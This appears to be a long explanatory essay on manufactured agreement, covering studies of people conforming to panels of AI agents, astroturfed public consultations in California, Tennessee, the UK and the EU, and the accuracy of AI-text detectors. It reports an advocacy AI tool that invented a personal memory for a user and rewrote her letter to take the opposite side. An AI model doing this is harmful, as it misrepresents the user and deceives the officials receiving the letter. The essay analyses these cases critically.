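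People seem to treat agreement between AI systems as evidence when a question has a right answer. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 260 people in Japan made 50 predictions each, with advice from one, three or five AI models. Depending on the task, they predicted a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. Each model was right 70% of the time.

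People followed the panel much more often when it was unanimous, but its size had little consistent effect. When people had initially disagreed with a panel of three on the income task, they switched to its answer 84% of the time if all three models agreed and 44% of the time if one disagreed. The corresponding rates were 56% and 28% on the reoffending task, and 63% and 35% on the dating task.

Following a unanimous panel of models is often sensible, and people who consulted three models predicted incomes slightly more accurately than people who consulted one (73.7% against 70.6%). But when a unanimous panel was wrong, people who had started with the right income prediction kept it only 21% of the time, compared with 60% when the panel was split. The researchers didn't assign unanimity at random, so some of this difference may come from the cases themselves.

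In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) compared factual questions with questions about values. Each of 127 people in the UK and the US held a group chat with three agents running on GPT-4o. In one condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In another, one opposed and two agreed. In a third, one opposed at first and the other two changed sides later.

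On factual questions, people's opinions changed fastest and most when all the agents disagreed with them. The estimates imply an average change, in either direction, of about 21 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 17 in the other conditions. Changes on questions of value were smaller and less consistent. People ended up more confident when the agents changed sides one by one than when a lone agent kept dissenting, although a change of sides is not new evidence. But some people suspected that the agents were coordinating and held their original opinion more strongly.

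These results suggest that a false consensus among agents is most dangerous on factual questions, where people treat agreement as evidence. On questions of value, it may influence people more through social pressure, which can also make them resist.

### Whether it matters that people know

Participants in Song and colleagues' study knew they were talking to AI, and three agents still shifted their opinions. None of these group experiments compared agents that people knew were AI with agents they thought were human, so it is unknown how much this knowledge matters. Tsuchiya and Baba came closest in a second study, where they gave a panel of three AI advisers a more human-like style. This did not increase conformity on average.

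Experiments with single chatbots suggest that labels do little to change a chatbot's influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people used the same flattering chatbot, either without a label or under one of three banners. The simplest banner read, "This chatbot is AI, not human." Another warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. The labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), labelling a discussion bot as AI made no significant difference to how many arguments participants expressed. That bot was designed to add missing arguments, not to promote one opinion.

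People are more willing to resist machines in some settings. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) reviews conformity experiments with robots, which have had mixed results. One version of Asch's experiment found significant conformity to robots, but another did not. Children have followed groups of robots where adults tended to resist.

An AI label on an account also doesn't show whether the account is independent of others, which is what matters most when counting how many voices agree. Five accounts marked "AI" could belong to five organisations with different models and sources, or they could all belong to one person.

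### How far the laboratory results reach

Most of these experiments measured opinions within minutes, and participants had little reason to leave. An internet user can scroll past a thread, and someone who agreed aloud to avoid embarrassment may return to their earlier view once alone, as participants' private answers in Venerina and colleagues' study suggest. Velez and colleagues found that hidden persuasion by a single chatbot had a tiny effect over eight weeks. They did not test a false majority, but their result is a reason to expect that false majorities, too, will have smaller effects outside the laboratory.

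Knowing the group also offers some protection. A long-standing member of a town forum may notice that nobody recognises the new opponents, while a newcomer or a journalist from elsewhere may not. False majorities should therefore work best when readers don't know the group or the issue is new. Weaver and colleagues' delay experiment complicates this, because people can remember an opinion but forget that it came from one stranger.

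### The cost of general suspicion

A reader who ignored all apparent agreement online would avoid being fooled by it, but would also ignore real majorities. Suppose a resident is 50% sure that most of the town opposes the street closure. A forum thread full of opponents would appear 90% of the time if that were true and 10% of the time if it weren't. By Bayes' rule, seeing such a thread should raise the resident's confidence to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1), or 90%.

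Suppose fake accounts make these threads more common, so that they appear 30% of the time even when most of the town doesn't oppose the closure. Confidence should then rise to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. The thread is now weaker evidence, but a resident who stays at 50% is ignoring useful information. The thread would be worthless as evidence only if it were just as likely to appear whichever side had the majority.

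People may also doubt only the majorities they disagree with. A politician who faces real opposition can exploit this by blaming bots. The fake accounts that criticised American data centres, for example, give supporters of data centres an excuse to dismiss real critics. An operator can therefore weaken public debate without persuading anyone, as long as people stop believing one another.

Labels can add to the problem. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labelling content as AI-generated makes it seem less accurate, although the wider effects were limited. Such a label is a fair warning if nobody checked the content, but many people now use a chatbot to polish a comment or write in a second language, and text that expresses their own opinion may look generated.

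## Manufactured support in public consultations

Governments, regulators and local councils often invite the public to comment on a proposal before they decide. People can usually reply without proving who they are, so a campaign can send many messages and try to pass them off as public opinion. Language models make it easy to write messages that look personal. AI's role in recent campaigns has varied widely, and there is no sign that a language model wrote any of the messages in one of the largest.

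### Why officials count messages

A single message from the public can tell officials something they didn't know, such as that closing the main street would cut off a bus route. Officials can also count messages to gauge how many people care about a proposal and which side they take. Fake messages mainly distort this count, although an invented personal story can also mislead an official who is looking for evidence.

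Officials can take numbers into account when they analyse responses to a consultation, even the written ones, although most consultations aren't votes. The UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) describes how officials analysed the answers to one held in late 2023. They reported percentages for the tick-box questions. For individuals' written answers, software grouped responses with similar wording, and at least two officials chose a theme for each group. For organisations' answers, officials judged the strength of a theme by how often it came up.

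The government didn't always follow the majority. When asked whether higher prices would reduce vaping among young people, 50.4% of consultation respondents said no and 42.2% said yes, but ministers still saw a strong case for making vapes less affordable. They also disregarded the views of 307 respondents who disclosed links to the tobacco industry, because an international treaty commits the UK to protecting health policy from that industry's interests.

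The numbers are also useful after a decision. The UK government's later document *tobacco and vapes packaging appearance and display* cites the 2023 consultation under the heading "Public support for change". The organisers of the 2017 net neutrality campaign also wanted a large count to justify a decision that the regulator's chairman already favoured.

Officials can discount messages that share the same text. In a UK consultation on plain packaging for tobacco, 665,989 of the 668,433 responses came from campaigns, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026). Officials could read the other 2,444 separately. A personal letter is harder to set aside because writing one takes time, which suggests that the sender cares. A campaign can use a language model to write letters that give the same impression without anyone taking that time.

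### Two early tests

In 2019, Max Weiss, then a Harvard student, tested whether a US government website would accept generated comments. Idaho had asked for permission to change its Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance to people on low incomes, and the federal government was inviting comments. Weiss trained GPT-2 on earlier comments about Medicaid and had a program submit 1,001 new ones, which made up 55% of the 1,810 comments received. He then told the agency that these comments were generated and withdrew them. People who tried to tell the generated comments from real ones did no better than guessing.

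Only about 800 real people had commented, so Weiss, a student, could outnumber them with one script. Most consultations attract little attention, which makes them easier targets than well-known ones. Weiss withdrew his comments before they could influence the decision, so the test couldn't show whether they would have influenced it.

In a study published in 2023, Kreps and Kriner tested whether politicians respond to generated letters. They sent more than 30,000 emails, some written by students and others by GPT-3, to about 7,000 US state legislators on six issues. The legislators' offices answered the generated emails only about 2 percentage points less often than the students' emails. This is evidence that generated letters pass as real, but not that they influence votes, because replying to a letter is a much smaller step than changing a vote.

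### Twenty thousand emails in California

In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District rejected two rules by seven votes to five. The district regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. The rules would have put fees on gas furnaces and water heaters and set rising sales targets for electric ones. The district's staff estimated that the cleaner air would prevent about 2,500 early deaths.

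Before the vote, the district received more than 20,000 comments against the rules, when most agenda items attract fewer than ten. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that they came through CiviClick, a company that has advertised itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the local gas utility, which opposed the rules. He didn't answer questions about who paid for the campaign.

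No published evidence settles whether AI wrote any of the emails. The *Los Angeles Times* broke the story, and GovTech reprinted its report as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Despite that headline, the article states that it is "not clear how AI was deployed". CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, later denied that the company had used AI in this campaign, but confirmed that it offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. A campaigner at the Sierra Club, which supported the rules, doubts his denial.

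The more serious allegation is that people's names appeared on letters they hadn't sent, which doesn't require AI. The district's staff had noticed that one email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that the agency itself had drafted, a mistake ordinary mailing software can make. They had also noticed that several messages appeared to be from different people but came from a single CiviClick address. There might be an innocent reason for this, since the company sends emails on behalf of its users.

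The volume isn't proof of fraud either. Clevinger said CiviClick had contacted more than half a million people in the region. If 20,000 of them each sent one message, the response rate would be about 4%, which doesn't seem impossible for a well-targeted campaign.

### What five replies can show

To find out whether the letters were genuine, the district's staff contacted 172 people whose names were on them. Five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a letter, and three said they knew nothing about it.

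Three out of five is 60%, but a sample this small is compatible with a wide range of true figures. Suppose the five were a random sample of the senders, and let p be the share of all senders who would disown their letters. The usual 95% confidence interval leaves out values of p that make the result too surprising. At the lower end, the chance of getting three or more denials in five replies is only 2.5%:

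10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ = 0.025

This gives p ≈ 0.147. At the upper end, the chance of getting three or fewer denials is 2.5%:

1 − 5p⁴(1 − p) − p⁵ = 0.025

This gives p ≈ 0.947, so the interval runs from about 15% to 95%. If there were 20,000 letters from 20,000 different people, that would mean between 3,000 and 19,000 disowned letters.

More replies would narrow the range, but the district would have had to contact many more people. The table assumes that 60% of those who reply disown their letters and that the response rate stays the same.

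| Replies | Denials | 95% interval | People to contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 15% to 95% | 172 |
| 20 | 12 | 36% to 81% | About 690 |
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 70% | About 3,440 |

The other problem is that 167 of the 172 people didn't reply, which a larger sample wouldn't solve. People whose names had been misused might be angry enough to reply, which would make the share of denials among the replies too high. But invented people can't reply, and real people can't if the address is false, which would make the share too low. If all 167 had really sent their letters, the share of denials among the 172 would be under 2%, and if none had, it would be almost 99%. Some people who denied sending a letter may also have forgotten clicking a button months earlier.

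The district rightly concluded that it couldn't judge the whole batch from so few replies, but the three denials are still a good reason to investigate, since a properly run campaign should produce none. Takemura describes similar complaints about CiviClick emails supporting a gas pipeline in North Carolina, where two county commissioners replied to constituents who turned out not to have written. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people disowned comments sent through another company, Speak4. Campaigners asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate the South Coast case, but neither had opened a formal investigation when Takemura wrote in spring 2026.

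It is equally hard to establish whether the emails decided the vote. Klink said in a sponsored article that CiviClick "made the ultimate difference", but a consultant has an incentive to say that. People inside the agency told the *Los Angeles Times* that the emails almost certainly had some influence. The board also faced other pressure. According to Klink, almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge them in court. The rules would have passed if two board members had voted differently, so even a modest influence could have mattered.

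### A letter that changed sides

AI's role was much clearer in an August 2026 campaign by a group called Neighbors for Strong Communities, which texted Californians about Paramount's planned takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and 11 other attorneys general were suing to block the deal. The texts warned that Paramount might leave the state, taking thousands of jobs with it, unless Bonta settled. The group's website offered to help people write to Bonta and suggested describing a time they or someone close to them had lost a job.

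Rachel Antell, a documentary producer who opposed the merger, tried the tool and took screenshots. Antell (2026) recounts in *I Typed ‘Block the Merger.’ AI Revised it to ‘Drop Your Opposition.’* typing one sentence into the form, thanking Bonta for working to block the merger and save media jobs. The tool produced a letter over Antell's name that recalled "a time when finding consistent work felt impossible", which Antell had not described, and asked Bonta to "drop your opposition" to the deal. The letter arrived as a draft in Antell's email account, so it would have reached Bonta only if Antell had pressed "send".

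Tanner Kelly, a co-founder of the group, also founded Influent, the company whose software wrote the letters. Kelly calls the letters "AI-assisted" rather than AI-generated, and says the software helps people tell their real stories. After the article appeared, Kelly wrote to Antell and admitted that the test had "uncovered something that should not have happened" (Antell, 2026, *Before Astroturfing for Paramount, Did This Firm Flack for Flock?*). Kelly also maintained that thousands of real Californians had taken part, and pointed out that Antell had knowingly entered an advocacy campaign to see how the system would handle an opposing message.

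Reversals may have been rare, since most people who oppose a merger wouldn't use a website that supports it. Only one altered letter is documented, and nobody outside the group knows how many others the tool altered. But the fault could also affect supporters. A person who favoured the merger and had never been out of work could have received the same invented memory, and would have had less reason to notice it or object.

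Kelly said the group had strengthened its safeguards to stop the system from inventing personal details. The passage Antell quotes doesn't mention reversed opinions. These are the worse error because each one adds a false supporter to one side and removes a real one from the other. By 10 September, the website showed the survey as closed. Antell had seen no public notice asking earlier participants to check their letters.

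The group hasn't named its funders. Kelly says it works independently of Paramount, and Warner Bros. Discovery has denied paying for the texts. Bonta's office would therefore have received letters from real people without knowing who had paid for the software that wrote them.

### Help for one side only

The same group had already campaigned in Knox County, Tennessee, where residents were arguing over Flock Safety cameras that read licence plates for the police. Sledge (2026), in *Facing Outraged Residents, Flock Got Help From Group That Uses AI*, reports that in July a resident, Ashley Smith, received a text asking for messages in support of the cameras. The group offered to use AI to draft an email to officials, but Smith noticed that it would do this only for people who said they supported the cameras. Smith wrote officials an angry email without the group's help.

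Antell cites a Facebook post in which another resident gave a similar account. According to the post, the website sent the finished message straight to the county commission, without the review step that the merger tool had. One Facebook post is weak evidence for such an important difference.

Neighbors for Strong Communities describes the campaign on its website as a partnership. It says Flock contributed its experience with public safety technology, while the group "independently designed and managed" the work with residents. Neither organisation answered Sledge's questions.

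A group that helps only one side write letters can produce a false majority even if every letter is honest. Suppose 1,000 residents receive a text, and 300 of them support the cameras while 700 oppose them. If 10% of the supporters send a letter drafted for them and only 1% of the opponents write their own, the commission receives 30 letters in favour and 7 against. So 81% of its mail supports the cameras, although 70% of the residents who got the text oppose them.

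This campaign failed when the commission voted in August to cancel the Flock contract. It may have won over some officials, but its opponents were numerous, local and already organised, and they exposed it during the debate. In California, the emails came under public scrutiny only after the vote. Smith's reaction suggests that such a campaign can also backfire, because the texts gave opponents a new reason to distrust the company.

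### The UK vaping consultation

The largest of these cases probably didn't require a language model. The UK's 2023 consultation on smoking and vaping received 118,756 responses. The Department of Health and Social Care classed 90,835 (76%) as fraudulent and analysed the other 27,921. According to the UK government, the fraudulent responses didn't move through the form as a person filling it in by hand would. Many were duplicates, and they arrived rapidly from a small number of internet addresses.

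The government disclosed the numbers in its response, but they attracted wide attention only in October 2026, when Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore published a study of them in the journal *Tobacco Control*. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) calls theirs the first peer-reviewed study to show large-scale bot interference in an official health policy consultation.

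Maani and Gilmore obtained details of responses to a smoking bill consultation through a freedom of information request. All the fraudulent responses consisted of multiple-choice answers, with nothing in the text boxes. All but two answered just three questions, and more than 99.9% of these opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Many reports attributed the fraudulent responses to AI, including Bowthorpe's *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’* (2026) and IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses In Failed Bid To Stop* (2026). But Maani and Gilmore's study describes only bots and automated responses, and doesn't identify the technology behind them, as Bot Mutiny points out.

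A short program can do this by ticking the same boxes thousands of times, and such programs existed long before ChatGPT. Someone may have asked a chatbot to help write the program, but there is no evidence of that either. The case shows how vulnerable a consultation can be to simple automation, but it shouldn't count as an example of what language models can do.

The false answers would have reversed the result. Among genuine respondents, 79.6% agreed that there should be restrictions on disposable vapes, 18% disagreed and 2.4% didn't know. The table applies those percentages to all 27,921 and counts every fraudulent response as a disagreement, as almost all of them were.

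| | Genuine responses | With fraudulent responses added |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | About 22,200 (80%) | About 22,200 (19%) |
| Disagree | About 5,000 (18%) | About 95,900 (81%) |
| Don't know | About 700 (2%) | About 700 (1%) |

Maani and Gilmore calculate that 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to disagree. The table gives 80.7%, probably because some genuine respondents skipped the question.

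About 18,000 false answers, a fifth of the number actually submitted, would have been enough to put opponents in the majority. That is roughly 320 a day over the eight-week consultation. Officials might not have noticed them if they had come from many different addresses and followed the normal path through the form. Maani told the *Guardian* that future campaigns may be harder to catch.

The accuracy of the department's classification remains uncertain. Maani and Gilmore couldn't check it independently because the department refused to release the technical data behind it. A small number of genuine responses could be among those removed, but it is hard to see how tens of thousands of people could have answered the same three questions in a way the form didn't allow.

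It is also unclear who was responsible. Maani and Gilmore found no basis for naming a source or sponsor, although they note that the pattern is consistent with earlier tobacco industry campaigns. In the government's figures, 64% of the respondents who disclosed tobacco industry links supported restrictions on disposable vapes, which is a small reason for caution about that suggestion. But those respondents may not speak for the companies, and a firm behind a covert campaign would be unlikely to disclose it. The government didn't ask about links to the vaping industry. No later investigation appears to have identified the sender.

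The ban on disposable vapes went ahead, and a department spokesperson told the *Guardian* that its controls had "worked effectively", which was true on this occasion. If the controls had failed, ministers might still have introduced the ban, as they were willing to overrule respondents on prices. But they would have had to defend it against an apparent majority of four to one, and opponents would have quoted that figure for years.

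### The EU tobacco consultation

In 2026, a campaign on a closely related subject did use AI to write its responses. The European Commission opened a consultation on its tobacco rules in May and received about 88,000 responses in a month, although similar consultations usually attract fewer than 1,000. Two Dutch news organisations, Pointer and NOS, analysed more than 65,000 of them and concluded that AI had generated 22,500, or about 35%. Nearly all of those came from one tool built by Philip Morris International, according to the National Committee Against Smoking's *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026).

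Posters in shops, emails to customers and online advertisements directed people to the tool, which mentioned Philip Morris only in small print. Users answered a few questions about what they smoked and which issues mattered to them, and the tool wrote a first-person response for them to submit. Of the 11 issues it offered, only one favoured stricter rules. In at least 50 cases, the tool added an argument against regulation that the user hadn't chosen. That is about 0.2% of the generated responses, so the list of issues probably affected the results much more.

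The National Committee Against Smoking campaigns against the tobacco industry, but Philip Morris doesn't deny running the tool. It says the campaign made it easier for individuals to take part in EU policy-making. In *Criticism of the EU Commission over the public consultation on tobacco* (Magenta, 2026), the company accuses its critics of trying to "silence the voices of European citizens". In *Motie van het lid Synhaeve c.s* (Synhaeve, 2026), Dutch members of parliament objected that such tools turn citizens into a conduit for a manufacturer's commercial position, and said British American Tobacco was using a similar one. The Dutch advertising watchdog reprimanded Philip Morris for breaking the ban on tobacco advertising, not for misrepresenting public opinion, according to DutchNews' *Philip Morris rebuked over AI campaign against EU tobacco rules*.

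The high number of responses doesn't prove that the opinions were insincere. The Critic argues that people respond to consultations when a proposal affects their daily lives, citing the 4.6 million responses to a 2018 EU consultation on daylight saving time. The magazine was defending a different consultation, on vape taxes, but the argument applies here too. Smokers and vapers have an interest in the rules, and many of those who used the Philip Morris tool presumably opposed stricter ones. The Commission can reasonably treat their responses as evidence that these people exist and object, but it has much less reason to treat 22,500 similar sets of arguments as 22,500 people's own reasons, or to infer from them what Europeans in general think.

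### The case for AI-assisted letters

Philip Morris has a commercial motive for defending its tool, but the argument that AI helps people take part is serious. Responding to consultations is hard work. The UK's vaping consultation had 27 text boxes of up to 300 words each, so a full response could run to 8,100 words. A company or charity can pay someone to write that, but a night-shift worker with two children probably can't find the time, and someone who speaks little English may not be able to do it. A language model can explain the questions, translate the answers and turn rough notes into clear paragraphs.

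The people who respond without such help aren't a fair sample of the public. In the UK consultation, people aged 45 to 54 made up 24% of individual respondents but 13% of the population, while those aged 75 or over made up 2% of respondents but 9% of the population. The published breakdown doesn't cover language or free time, so it can't show how many people those barriers kept out. No one has shown that AI tools bring in underrepresented groups. The tools might mostly help people who would have responded anyway to write more.

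Campaigns also guided people's answers long before AI. The British health charity Action on Smoking and Health (ASH) publishes advice for supporters who want to respond to government proposals. Its *have your say on tobacco and vape packaging appearance and display* tells readers that they can simply agree with every proposal, and that a full response will help counter people linked to the industry who disagree with everything. Anyone who accepts this as ordinary campaigning cannot object to the Philip Morris tool only because it steered people towards an answer.

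Better objections to the Philip Morris tool are that it played down its owner's name and wrote personal-sounding reasons for its users, whereas readers of the ASH guide know whose advice they are following and tick the boxes themselves. An official can recognise identical ticks as a campaign, but may take a differently worded letter about someone's own experience as evidence that the person thought about the question.

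A useful test of these tools is whether they will help someone who disagrees with their owner. An ordinary chatbot will usually draft a letter for either side. The Flock tool reportedly offered nothing to opponents, the merger tool reversed an opponent's message, and the Philip Morris tool gave supporters of stricter rules one option out of 11. Campaign groups may help only their own side, but the number of letters then reflects how well they campaigned more than how many people agree with them.

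The sender's approval is a weaker safeguard than it looks. The people the tool is meant to help, those who are short of time or read little English, are also the least able to check a fluent draft for claims they never made. In the autocomplete experiments, people who wrote with a slanted assistant moved towards its opinion, so a sender may sincerely approve an argument that the tool has just supplied.

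Even so, rejecting every letter that AI helped to write would punish people for using a tool that many professionals use every day, and would leave consultations to those who already write easily. It wouldn't have removed any of the fraudulent responses from the UK consultation, since none of them contained any writing. Commenting on the UK case, Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos told the *Guardian* that each barrier against bots also makes it harder for real people to take part.

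## Telling real agreement from manufactured agreement

A council that receives 20,000 comments on a street closure can check whether AI wrote them, whether the accounts behind them act together, whether the people named on them sent them, and what residents in general think. Each question needs its own method, and answering one does not answer the others.

| Question | Method | What a correct answer leaves open |
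|---|---|---|
| Did AI write the text? | Text detector | Whether the sender exists and agrees with it |
| Do the accounts act together? | Coordination analysis | Whether they are fake or part of an ordinary campaign |
| Did the named person send it? | Contacting senders, or checking identity | Whether the senders are typical of the public |
| What does the population think? | Random-sample survey | Whether the majority is right |

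### How accurate text detectors are

The best detectors now wrongly flag very few long human-written texts as AI-written. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared general-purpose language models with Pangram, a leading commercial detector, on more than 36,000 documents. Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the texts written entirely by AI. Out of 9,687 English texts by people, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. One of the researchers works for the company that makes Pangram, but the general-purpose models did about as well, so the result doesn't favor only that company's product. The documents averaged about 750 words, much longer than a typical forum post.

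AI-text detectors can become much less accurate when a new model appears. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 models rewrite scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT, then tested the version of Pangram current in September 2026. It flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts, but missed between 6.5% and 79.8% of the rewrites, depending on which model produced them. Pangram has since retired that version, and rewrites of human work are probably harder to recognise than text a model writes from scratch.

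The researchers also built their own detectors. A set of 23, one for each model, together caught nearly every rewrite but wrongly flagged about one in eight human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 models flagged fewer than 1% of human abstracts but missed a third of the newest model's rewrites.

Short texts are another weak point. Many detectors score each token and average the scores. An average over a few tokens varies more by chance, so more human passages cross a threshold that was right for long ones. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, give a formula for this. If a threshold wrongly flags 1% of human passages that are n₀ tokens long, the share it wrongly flags at a length of n tokens is:

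1 − Φ(2.33 × √(n/n₀))

Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution below x, and 1% of the distribution lies above 2.33. The false-flag rate rises to 5% for passages half as long and 12% for passages a quarter as long.

The formula assumes that human text gets the same average score at every length. Janga and Zhan tested three freely available detectors and found this to be true only of Binoculars. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of 200-token human passages (about 150 words), Binoculars flagged 29% of 10-token human passages. Setting a separate threshold for each length brought false flags back to about 5%, but Binoculars then caught only 11% of AI passages at 10 tokens and 59% at 200. Janga and Zhan recommend giving no judgment when a text is too short, which seems right for one-line comments. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that the detection company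 Turnitin suggests a minimum of 300 words.

Writing style can also mislead a detector. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 public detectors on papers that non-native English speakers had written before ChatGPT. The share wrongly flagged as AI-written ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the detector. Simple methods that measure how predictable the words are did worst, while Binoculars flagged almost none. Professional human editing raised the false-flag rate for some detectors and lowered it for others. One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the papers.

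Detection errors are harder to define when someone drafts a text and asks a chatbot to polish it. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had a model improve the prose of published abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the polished versions of abstracts from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25. GPTZero, another commercial detector, flagged 38% and 49% of the same two groups. Neither flagged any of the 2013–15 originals. The detectors correctly identified AI wording in the polished abstracts they flagged, but the ideas still came from the original writers.

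Desai and colleagues therefore asked models to judge the ideas separately. In a sample of 860 documents, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 97% accuracy in identifying whether a person or a model had supplied the ideas. The source of the ideas is closer to what an official wants to know, although a sender can sincerely agree with an argument that a model suggested.

The results also depend on how people read a detector's labels. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero's false flags increase about tenfold if users count "mixed" and low-confidence results as AI. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compares Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI-generated. The two detectors gave different labels to 118 articles, and in 108 of those cases Pangram's label was AI-generated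 and GPTZero's was human.

### Why AI authorship is a poor test of fraud

Suppose that people wrote 15,000 of the council's 20,000 comments themselves and AI wrote the other 5,000. Residents used a chatbot for 4,000 of the AI-written comments and approved the results. A campaign sent the remaining 1,000 in the names of people who never agreed. If a detector catches 95% of AI text and wrongly flags 1% of human text, the number it flags is:

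0.95 × 5,000 + 0.01 × 15,000 = 4,900

About 950 of these, or 19%, are fraudulent. If the council deleted every flagged comment, it would also delete 3,950 genuine ones. Changing the detector makes surprisingly little difference to that percentage:

| Detector | Comments flagged | Fraudulent among them | Fraudulent comments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95% of AI text, flags 1% of human text | 4,900 | 950 (19%) | 50 |
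| Makes no mistakes | 5,000 | 1,000 (20%) | 0 |
| Catches 20% of AI text, flags no human text | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 800 |
| Catches 11% of AI text, flags 5% of human text | 1,300 | 110 (8%) | 890 |

Even if a detector identified AI-written comments perfectly, only 20% of the comments it flagged would be fraudulent, because the example assumes that a fifth of AI-written comments are. The result depends heavily on that invented figure. If 4,000 of the 5,000 AI-written comments were fraudulent, 78% of the comments flagged by the original detector would be too.

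Nobody knows what share of AI-written comments are genuine, but honest use of AI is common. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, estimated that models had helped write about 18% of the text in complaints to the US consumer finance regulator by late 2024. The estimate was slightly higher in areas where fewer people have degrees (19.9% against 17.4%), so a ban on AI-written comments might exclude some of the people consultations already struggle to reach. However, the estimate was lower outside highly urban areas, and area-level figures don't show which individuals used AI.

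A detector could still help the council decide whom to contact first. In the original example, 19% of flagged comments are fraudulent, compared with 0.3% of the rest. But the detector helps only because the hypothetical campaign used AI to write every fraudulent comment. It would not help when people respond by ticking boxes, as in the UK vaping consultation.

### Estimating AI use across many texts

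Detectors are better at estimating how much of a large collection AI wrote. If a detector flags a share f of all the texts, catches a share c of AI text and wrongly flags a share w of human text, the true AI share is:

(f − w) / (c − w)

In the council's case, this gives (0.245 − 0.01) / (0.95 − 0.01) = 0.25, which is exactly right even though the detector misjudged 400 individual comments. The estimate is most vulnerable to an error in c. If the detector caught only half of a new model's text because it was harder to recognise, a council that still assumed 95% would estimate the AI share at 13% instead of 25%.

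In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) report that the share of Swedish parliamentary motions flagged by a detector of LLM-generated text rose from 0.03% in the 2021–22 session to 6.5% in 2025–26. For written statements in the UK Parliament, the share rose from 0.13% in 2021 to 2.1% in early 2026. The researchers searched the texts for any mention of AI assistance and found none. The politicians who submitted these texts are real and presumably support what they signed, so undisclosed AI writing isn't evidence of invented support.

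In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) apply the same approach to American and Chinese government documents. Although Pangram partly funded their work, they advise reporting overall trends and avoiding confident claims about single documents.

### Whether accounts act together

Coordination analysis looks for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent, whether people or language models wrote their posts. For example, the accounts may share the same links within seconds of one another or always like the same posts. Investigators can use similar evidence in a consultation, such as the bursts of identical comments on net neutrality. Social media platforms are in the best position to do coordination analysis because they can also see login times and IP addresses.

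In a large dataset, some independent accounts will look coordinated by chance. Ten thousand accounts form about 50 million pairs. If two independent accounts have a one-in-a-million chance of looking suspiciously alike, about 50 pairs will do so. Analysts therefore need larger clusters or several kinds of evidence before they can conclude that one operator controls a group.

Outsiders rarely have a complete list of the accounts an operator controls, so they can't easily tell how often this analysis is wrong. Schroeder and colleagues recommend the method but give no error rates. They acknowledge that real grassroots campaigns also produce sudden bursts of activity. When a union emails its members, thousands of them may post similar messages within an hour. A detector that flags such bursts will catch genuine campaigns along with fake ones.

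Investigators will probably mistake coordinated accounts for independent ones more often, since AI-controlled accounts can vary both their wording and their timing. Finding coordination is useful evidence, but failing to find it doesn't show that the accounts are independent. Coordinated accounts aren't necessarily dishonest, so investigators also need to know whether the accounts conceal who runs them.

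### Checking who sent a message

The most direct way to test whether someone misused people's names is to contact the supposed senders. If the council contacted a random 400 of its 20,000 commenters and all of them replied, it would expect about 20 denials. It could then estimate that roughly 3% to 8% of the comments were fraudulent. But few people may reply. In the California case, only five of 172 did. Immediately asking each sender to click a confirmation link would probably work better, but a click shows only that someone controls the email address.

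Official identity checks are stronger and more intrusive. Schroeder and colleagues point out that millions of people online have no identification, that biometric checks create privacy risks, and that criminals can take over verified accounts. A real-name rule could also endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. Even in a small town, an employee may not want to criticise the council's plans under a name the boss will recognise.

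Proof of personhood is a possible compromise. An organisation checks once that an applicant is a real person who hasn't already registered, then issues a digital credential. A website can confirm that the credential is valid and accept it only once per consultation, without learning the holder's name. Schroeder and colleagues favour this kind of verified but anonymous posting, with periodic rechecks to limit the use of stolen accounts. People must still trust the issuer, and anyone who can't get a credential can't take part.

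Requiring a credential would have stopped the 19-year-old who sent over 7.7 million net neutrality comments, but it wouldn't show whether a real person had read a letter or agreed with it. Everyone who used Philip Morris's tool, for example, could have met that requirement.

Schroeder and colleagues also suggest small subscription fees for social media accounts. At one dollar each, 7.7 million identities would cost $7.7 million, which would deter a teenager. But 20,000 would cost only $20,000, which the broadband industry could have paid from the $4.2 million budget of its 2017 campaign. Charging people to comment on a public decision would also exclude people who can't or won't pay.

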